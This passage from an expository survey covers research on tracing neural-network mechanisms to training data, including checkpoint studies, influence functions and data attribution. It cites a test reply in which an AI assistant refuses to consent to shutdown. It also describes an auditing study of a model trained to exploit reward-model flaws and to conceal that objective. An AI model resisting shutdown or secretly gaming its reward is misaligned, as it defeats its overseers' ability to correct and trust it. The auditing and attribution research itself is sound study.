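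The second experiment is closer to the problem of underdetermination. Transformers learned to decide whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. The training data left out incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, such as "())(". A network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. A network that checks nesting rejects all the omitted strings, while one that only compares counts accepts them all. Most models trained on the original data learned to count, and the average accuracy on the omitted strings was 31%.

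According to the theory, if two methods have equal loss, training should favour the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for examples that would raise λ for one method more than for the other. They found that the nesting method was especially sensitive to strings such as "(()())))", which would be correct without the last two parentheses. After they added more such strings to the training data, all 100 newly trained models learned to count. The added examples changed which method the networks learned, even though both methods correctly reject them.

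A different set of added strings raised the average accuracy to 50%, which means more models checked the nesting. Wang and Murfet had chosen these strings to raise λ for counting, but λ fell for both methods, and fell further for nesting. The data therefore had the effect they intended, but for a reason they had not predicted. They suspect that their changes to the data were too large for the theory, which describes very small changes.

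These experiments are the strongest evidence for this programme because they tested causes by changing the data and retraining. They don't show that people can choose a mechanism from the training data, objective and optimizer alone. To find the right strings, Wang and Murfet measured 30 networks that had already learned one method or the other, and they knew what both methods were. Their technique also assumes that gradient descent prefers the same solutions as Bayesian learning, which is a hypothesis with some support. Influence functions, which estimate how training examples affect a model's predictions, are a closely related technique.

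### Features across checkpoints of larger models

Other researchers follow individual features through training. The main difficulty is recognizing the same feature in two checkpoints, because tools that extract features from each checkpoint separately produce lists with no common numbering. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used a crosscoder, a small network that learns one shared list of features for several checkpoints. Each feature can have a different direction and strength in each checkpoint, and its strength is near zero in checkpoints where it is absent.

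They applied it to the middle layer of three open models, each with about a billion weights: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM. The task was subject-verb agreement. For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if they set the feature to zero, then calculated how the total effect was divided among three checkpoints.

In Pythia, accuracy on agreement rose from near 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. After 1 billion tokens, the important features included detectors for particular pieces of words, such as the "ans" in "vans". By 4 billion, they included one for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students" and "bloggers". The features continued to change after that, although accuracy hardly did. For a detector for prepositions, 99% of the total effect across the three checkpoints came at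 the last one, after 286 billion tokens. A detector for "man" was important at the first and last checkpoints but contributed almost nothing at the second.

Early in training, BLOOM had some features specific to a single language, such as a detector for English main verbs. By the end, its languages shared more features, especially English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer with the others, and most of the features Hindi did share responded to punctuation or parentheses.

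This method finds parts that nobody had described and shows when in training they become important, which the scores for induction heads cannot do. But a mechanism also includes the connections between features, which Bayazit and colleagues leave for later work. They estimated the features' effects from gradients instead of disabling every feature, and they acknowledge that labelling features is partly subjective and that early checkpoints are harder to interpret. They also did not change the training to test why a feature forms.

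Xuyang Ge and colleagues also tracked features across checkpoints in 2025. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) examined four layers in each of two Pythia models of different sizes. It describes a scaffold of features that researchers can identify early in training and that the model later seems to depend on. Its evidence includes experiments that disable features, but it does not establish what causes the scaffold to form.

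### Tests against a known circuit

Measures such as λ are meant to help researchers study networks whose mechanisms are unknown. To test whether these measures respond to mechanisms at all in a larger model, Ji and colleagues needed a model whose mechanism they had found by other means. They used standard interventions to identify a circuit for closing brackets in Pythia-1B. The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, along with other components. When they removed the activation directions that represent which brackets are open, the model's accuracy at choosing the closing bracket fell from 61% to 15%. Removing random directions made almost no difference.

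They then measured how sensitive the model's predictions were to small changes in each component's weights, and compared this with the effect of disabling the component. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in the two measures had a typical correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend common to the whole model. It was still 0.50 when they replaced the effect of disabling each component with the median effect across components.

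An estimate closer to λ, which counts the constrained directions, was more specific to each component, but its changes barely correlated with changes in causal effect for components inside the circuit (0.09, compared with 0.47 for those outside it). Ji and colleagues explain that a component of the circuit becomes more important by growing along directions that are already constrained, which adds nothing to the count. A researcher who tracked only this estimate could therefore miss the circuit getting stronger.

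At the last checkpoint, ranking the components by their estimated λ gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of disabling each one, with a correlation of 0.64. For brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified a circuit, the correlation was 0.16.

Ji and colleagues also found that, at this size, the usual sampling method moved each weight by several times its typical magnitude and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the region around the checkpoint. When the samples were pulled toward the checkpoint strongly enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected little except the pull. They instead restricted their samples to changes that preserved the predictions. Other researchers have applied these methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to another model with 9 billion, but they had no independently identified circuit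 to check the results against.

The computation required limits how much of a training run anyone can examine. Wang and Murfet describe susceptibilities as computationally demanding to estimate even for a model with 3 million weights. For a model with a billion weights, a crosscoder for one layer of three checkpoints takes about 12 hours on a high-end processor, and Bayazit and colleagues expect difficulties beyond 7 billion weights. Ji and colleagues measured all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints, or 22,176 combinations, for one model and one artificial task. They had to find the bracket circuit by the usual interventions before they could interpret any of those measurements.

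## Training-data attribution: tracing behaviour to examples

Checkpoints let researchers find out when a structure forms, but not which training examples made it form. Training-data attribution tries to identify those examples by estimating how a particular output of the network would have differed if certain examples had been left out of training or given more or less weight.

### Retraining and the influence function

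Researchers get the reference answer by removing the examples, training again with everything else unchanged, and comparing the outputs of the two networks. This tests causes directly, but it takes a whole training run for each set of examples. At the speed of the original run, testing a thousand of OPEN-1B's documents one at a time would occupy its 48 processors for more than 70 years.

Statisticians had a cheaper method for simpler models, the influence function, long before anyone applied it to neural networks. It treats removal as an extreme case of a small change. If the weight of an example z in the objective rises by a small amount ε, the best weights θ* move at the rate

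dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

Here ∇L(z, θ*) is the gradient of the loss on z at the trained weights θ*, and the minus sign means that giving z more weight lowers the loss on it. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over all the training data, and it measures how sharply that loss curves upwards as the weights move away from θ*. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the weights move further in directions where the average loss curves less.

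Each of n examples has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The effect on some output f also depends on ∇f, the rate at which f changes with each weight:

change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The simplest model for testing the influence function is an average. The mean of 1, 2 and 6 is 3, which is the value of θ that minimizes the average of ½(θ − z)² over the three numbers. Removing the 6 lowers the mean to 1.5, so the true change is −1.5. At θ = 3, the gradient of the loss for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and the Hessian is 1. Since f is θ, ∇f is 1. The influence function therefore gives an estimated change of ⅓ × (−3) = −1.

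The estimate is too small because removing one of three numbers is a large change. In general, removing a number z from a set of n changes the mean by (θ* − z)/(n − 1), while the estimate is (θ* − z)/n. With a thousand numbers, the two differ by only 0.1%.

### The first tests on neural networks

Koh and Liang (2017) brought the method into modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They avoided computing the full Hessian by calculating only its product with one vector at a time. For a model the size of OPEN-1B, the full Hessian would have about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ entries. For a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted effects of removing examples closely matched the effects of retraining without them. For a small neural network with 2,616 weights, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.86.

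The second test was easier than it sounds because Koh and Liang removed only the 100 examples with the largest estimated influence, one at a time, and each time continued training from the finished weights instead of retraining from scratch.

In one of Koh and Liang's examples, attribution revealed a problem that inspecting the model's weights might have missed. They trained a linear model to predict which diabetic patients would soon return to hospital. The records of 20,000 patients included 24 children, 3 of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not, so 3 of the remaining 4 had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The weight for being a child did not stand out, since 14 of the model's 127 features had larger ones. But when they calculated how much each training example influenced the prediction for one misclassified child,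 the 4 children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

### A different question in deep networks

The formula assumes that the training data have a single best set of weights and that training has reached it. Neither assumption holds for deep networks. In the model whose loss is (u + v)², for example, H has no inverse because raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. To get an invertible matrix, practitioners add a small positive number λ to each diagonal entry of H. This step, called damping, adds curvature in every direction.

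In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found three main reasons why influence estimates often disagree with retraining. A network retrained from its initial weights may reach a different solution from one trained further from its finished weights. Damping keeps the weights near their current values, which ordinary retraining does not. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so further training changes the network even if no example is removed. Errors in the mathematical approximations contributed much less.

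Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity. They estimate how the finished network's weights would change if they no longer had to fit z, but the weights and the network's predictions on the training data had to stay close to what they are now. The solution to this modified problem is called the proximal Bregman response function. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random examples one at a time and compared the estimated changes in test loss with three reference answers. The correlations were as follows.

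| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Continuing from the finished weights | The modified question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple layered network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals per network, the individual figures in the first two columns are imprecise, but neither column shows any sign of the close agreement seen in the third.

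Bae and colleagues argue that the modified question is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It may even be the better question where retraining mostly measures the effect of training for longer. But the difference matters a great deal for explaining mechanisms. Suppose someone wants to know whether a network would still have learned to count brackets, instead of checking how they nest, if certain strings had been missing from the training data. That question is about a different training run, whereas the modified question starts with a network that already counts, and it penalizes any large change in the network's predictions.

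Researchers still use both standards. *Groups Don't Move as One*, a 2026 paper on removing several examples together, evaluates its estimates against the modified question rather than against retraining.

### Influential documents in large language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. They made the inverse Hessian practical to compute by treating each layer separately and approximating its part of the table with two much smaller tables. They also left out some of the layers' weights, including those in attention, and searched only a fraction of the training text.

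One test case was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and explains that it enjoys living and learning. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts merely shared phrases with the reply. One discussed Anglican churches that had grown used to "existing" under their own authority, and another mentioned a government with no right to "continue existing". For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential texts shared few words with the reply but had a related theme, including a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal wants its human crew to stay and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Larger models also showed more abstract influence in mathematics, programming and text in several languages.

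Influence was spread over many texts, so typical outputs do not seem to come from memorizing a handful of them. A text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. For a question about the capital of France, a document that mentions "Paris" before "the capital of France" would therefore have little influence. This suggests that whatever mechanism the network uses to get from the prompt phrase to the answer phrase does not also work in reverse.

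Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the modified question but did not establish how well that question captures training itself. They expected influence functions to miss "the formation of complex circuits" and large rearrangements of a network's representations, which are the changes that researchers who study checkpoints most want to explain.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same technique to test whether language models solve mathematical problems by retrieving answers. They expected retrieval to make a few documents matter a lot, each for its own question, and a general procedure to draw on many documents, each with a small effect on many questions of the same type.

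They studied two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model, they ranked 5 million documents by their influence on the model's answer. Ranking a model's entire training text for a single question would take about as much computation as training the model, so they used a sample and processed the questions together.

The models seemed to answer factual questions by retrieval. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of these questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. Answers to mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when the sample contained them. In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document that influenced one mathematical question tended to influence others of the same type. For questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential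 documents often included code or formulas for calculating slopes.

The rankings estimate effects on the probability of an answer, not on whether the model gets it right. To test whether influential documents also affect accuracy, Ruis and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of the 7-billion-weight model without them. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. This supports the method for fine-tuning, but they could not repeat the test for the initial training.

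The results are good evidence against simple retrieval, at least for the three types of problem tested, but they do not reveal the procedure inside the model. When asked to calculate (7 − 4) × 7, the smaller model writes that 7 − 4 is 3 and that 3 × 7 is 21. It may have learned to write those steps from documents with worked solutions, but it still has to compute each answer internally. Claude 3.5 Haiku described the schoolbook method of addition while using two parallel routes that are not part of that method. An influential document that explains a procedure is therefore weak evidence that the network follows it.

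### Differentiating through the training run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) returned to the original question of what retraining would do. They first fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, because no method can trace differences between seeds, like those among the hundred BERT models, to the presence of particular examples. With the randomness fixed, retraining a specific network without some of its data has one definite result.

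MAGIC calculates how that result depends on the weight of every training example by differentiating through the whole run, from the last step back to the first. Using the numbers 1, 2 and 6 again, suppose θ starts at 0 and gradient descent takes two steps with a learning rate of 0.5, moving θ to 1.5 and then 2.25. After the first step, the rate of change of θ with respect to the weight of the 6 is 0.5 × 6/3 = 1. The second step halves the distance to the mean, so half of this effect remains, and the 6 contributes a further 0.5 × (6 − 1.5)/3 = 0.75. The total rate is 1.25, so removing the 6 should lower the result by about 1.25. Rerunning the two steps without the 6, with the other weights unchanged, lowers it by about 1.42.

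Unlike the classical formula, this calculation does not assume that training has finished or that there is only one solution. It needs the recipe and the history of the run, including the intermediate weights, which researchers can save or recompute.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets containing 1% of the training data, retraining, and measuring the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. For ResNet-9, an image classifier, the average correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss.

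These are the closest matches to retraining among the methods discussed here, but the conditions were favourable. Fine-tuning may be an easy case because it seems to be close to the lazy regime, in which outputs change nearly linearly. The predictions also became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, because the method extrapolates linearly from the original training set. The method works only if training responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard training procedures do not meet this condition. They could often get around this by training normally for a few hundred steps first, but then they could not attribute anything to the data from those steps. A linear prediction could also miss a sudden switch from one mechanism to another.

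The other obstacle is computing time. Each output requires its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that needs fewer passes to attribute many outputs. A single pass can measure the data's influence on a weighted sum of outputs as easily as on one output. If many outputs depend on the data in similar ways, a few well-chosen sums can approximate all the individual influences well. For the same number of passes, the method outperformed the alternatives on ResNet-9 and on a language model with 92 million weights, which is far smaller than the models Grosse and colleagues studied.

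The software library *dattri-LLM* (2026) computes attribution scores 3.2 times as fast on average as the fastest earlier libraries, but the scores are unchanged and so no more accurate. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual calculation in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They train a model slightly towards and slightly away from a text it has generated, then look for training examples on which its loss changes. They report better results than earlier methods but still call finding the data behind an output "a fundamental open problem".

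### Examples and the computation they produce

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution is distinctively good for explanation, because the examples that mattered most to a model in the past are not necessarily the best ones to show it next. Even if we could measure the exact effect of every training example on every output, this would explain an output only in one sense, by identifying the data that made it more or less likely, and would not describe the computation that those data produced.

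The list of influential training examples can sometimes show that two systems compute their answers differently. Koh and Liang trained a neural network that had already learned from many other images, and a classical method that compares pixels, to distinguish dogs from fish. Both correctly classified the same picture of a clownfish. For the classical method, the most helpful training images were superficially similar to the picture, and images of dogs mostly hurt the prediction. For the neural network, influence depended much less on pixel similarity. Its most helpful images shared the distinctive features of a clownfish, and some images of dogs helped too. These differences were good evidence that the systems had reached the same answer in different ways.

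The reverse inference fails, however, because two networks can have identical influences and different internals. For example, a network that computes uvx triples its input both when u = 1 and v = 3 and when u = 3 and v = 1. In the first case, the hidden unit copies the input and the second weight triples it. In the second, the first weight triples the input before it reaches the hidden unit. Exchanging u and v turns every gradient and second derivative of one network into those of the other, so each training example has exactly the same influence on every output in both. Finding out what the hidden unit represents would require looking at its activation.

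This difference is trivial, but the problem is general, because an influence score adds up effects over all the weights and does not show how the weights work together. Grosse and colleagues recovered some detail by dividing influence among layers, and found the most abstract patterns concentrated in the middle layers. They also inferred from the influential texts that a model playing a role is probably imitating similar behaviour in its training data rather than doing sophisticated planning. The texts support the idea that the model learned from descriptions of such behaviour, but a model could learn from stories to represent a character's goals and choose its words accordingly, just as Claude learned from verse to choose a rhyme before starting a line. Deciding between these possibilities requires evidence from the activations.

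### Tracing one circuit to its data

Researchers who have already identified part of a mechanism can apply attribution to that part. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) replaced the output f in the influence function with a score for how well a component performs its task, and restricted the gradients and the Hessian to the component's own weights. For an induction head, the score could be the attention measure that researchers use to find such heads. The modified function then estimates how much each training example helped to form that head.

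They tested the estimates by retraining Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. During the period when induction heads normally form, they either blocked the updates from the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, or repeated those examples. Blocking them delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form earlier. Blocking or repeating randomly chosen examples had almost no effect. The results for previous-token heads were similar.

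Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX documents and a meaningless string that repeats "Aczg". A person might have guessed this from the task, since a head that copies earlier text is most useful where text repeats. Chen, Luo and Pan also changed the data to speed up or slow down the development of induction heads, and the models' ability to learn from context improved or worsened at the same time. This supports the long-suspected link between the heads and that ability, although repetitive text might also improve the ability in another way.

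The retrained models eventually reached similar induction-head scores whether the researchers had removed or repeated the influential examples. The heads developed to some extent even when the researchers blocked a random 95% of the examples. So the influential examples mostly determined how fast the heads formed. The heads formed because of the data as a whole, which makes it somewhat misleading to attribute them to particular documents.

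Different induction heads in the smallest model also shared many of their top examples, while other heads had different ones. Knowing these examples would help a researcher predict that a model will have induction heads, but not which heads they will be or how the work will be divided among them.

Chen, Luo and Pan also applied their method to OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The influential texts again contained recognizable patterns, but retraining models of this size was too expensive, so they did not test whether the texts affected the heads as estimated.

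The method needs a known component and a score for it, which normally come from reverse engineering. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tries to relax this requirement by fitting a simple set of rules that predicts a model's behaviour from its internal features, then tracing changes in the rules to individual training examples. Researchers can use this approach where nobody has found a circuit, but it explains the fitted rules, and the model may compute its behaviour differently.

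### Forecasting what a dataset will teach

Attribution usually starts with a finished model and traces its behaviour back to the training data. In *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) instead used a model's internals to predict how fine-tuning on a dataset would change it. Their work is relevant to problems such as emergent misalignment.

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up. Finding one requires only a description of the trait. Another language model uses the description to write instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, along with questions that could bring it out. Researchers then record the activations of the model being studied as it answers the questions under each kind of instruction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*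 (2025) explains that the vector is the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of instruction. Adding the vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

To forecast the effect of a dataset, Chen and colleagues compared its answers with the ones the model would have given to the same prompts. If a(x, y) is the model's average activation on answer y to prompt x, and v is a persona vector of length 1, they calculated the average over the dataset of

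[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v,

where y is the dataset's answer and y′ is the model's own. Subtracting the model's own answer removes the effect of the prompt. For example, questions about a villain might activate the direction for malice whatever the answer, and a dataset of such questions would otherwise look dangerous even if the answers taught the model nothing new.

Datasets that scored higher on a trait generally produced models with more of it. The scores also predicted the effects of individual examples from real conversations, including some that a language-model filter had not flagged as problematic. In a separate measurement, the shift in activations along a persona vector after fine-tuning correlated with the change in the model's behaviour, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97 depending on the trait and the model.

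The forecast takes into account the starting model as well as the dataset, and it takes much less computation than fine-tuning a model on every candidate dataset. But a persona vector describes a tendency, not a circuit, and the method can only predict changes in traits that someone has thought to describe. The main tests used two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights, so they don't show how well the forecasts hold for much larger models.

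### An auditing game

These methods all assume that researchers know which behaviour they want to explain. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) set up a harder problem. They gave a language model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in these programs. According to one document, reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, even where it did not belong. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws and not to reveal that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit flaws that had appeared only in the documents. This suggested that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever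 reward models supposedly scored highly, not just a list of habits.

Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three identified the objective. Between them, they searched the data, wrote prompts designed to expose the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, tools that split activations into features. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

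The successes show that skilled people can uncover an objective of this kind without knowing in advance what to look for. It is much harder to tell which kind of access made the difference, because the fourth team, which failed, had neither the data nor the internals. The teams also differed in skill, and only one team lacked both kinds of access, so chance could explain its failure.

The training data were also unusually informative because the invented documents described the flaws in plain language, so a team that found them was close to the answer. Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning would be harder to find by searching the data, since neither the insecure code nor the lists of numbers describe what the model learns from them.

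The two kinds of evidence also weren't independent in practice. Researchers generally work out what a feature represents by reading texts on which it is active, so a team that began with the activations could also end up reading about reward models. Marks and colleagues later compared eight auditing techniques, but the people who ran the comparison already knew the objective, which makes relevant clues easier to recognize. A fairer test of data against internals would need several comparable teams with only the data, several with only the weights, and others with both or neither. It would also need hidden objectives that the training documents don't spell out.
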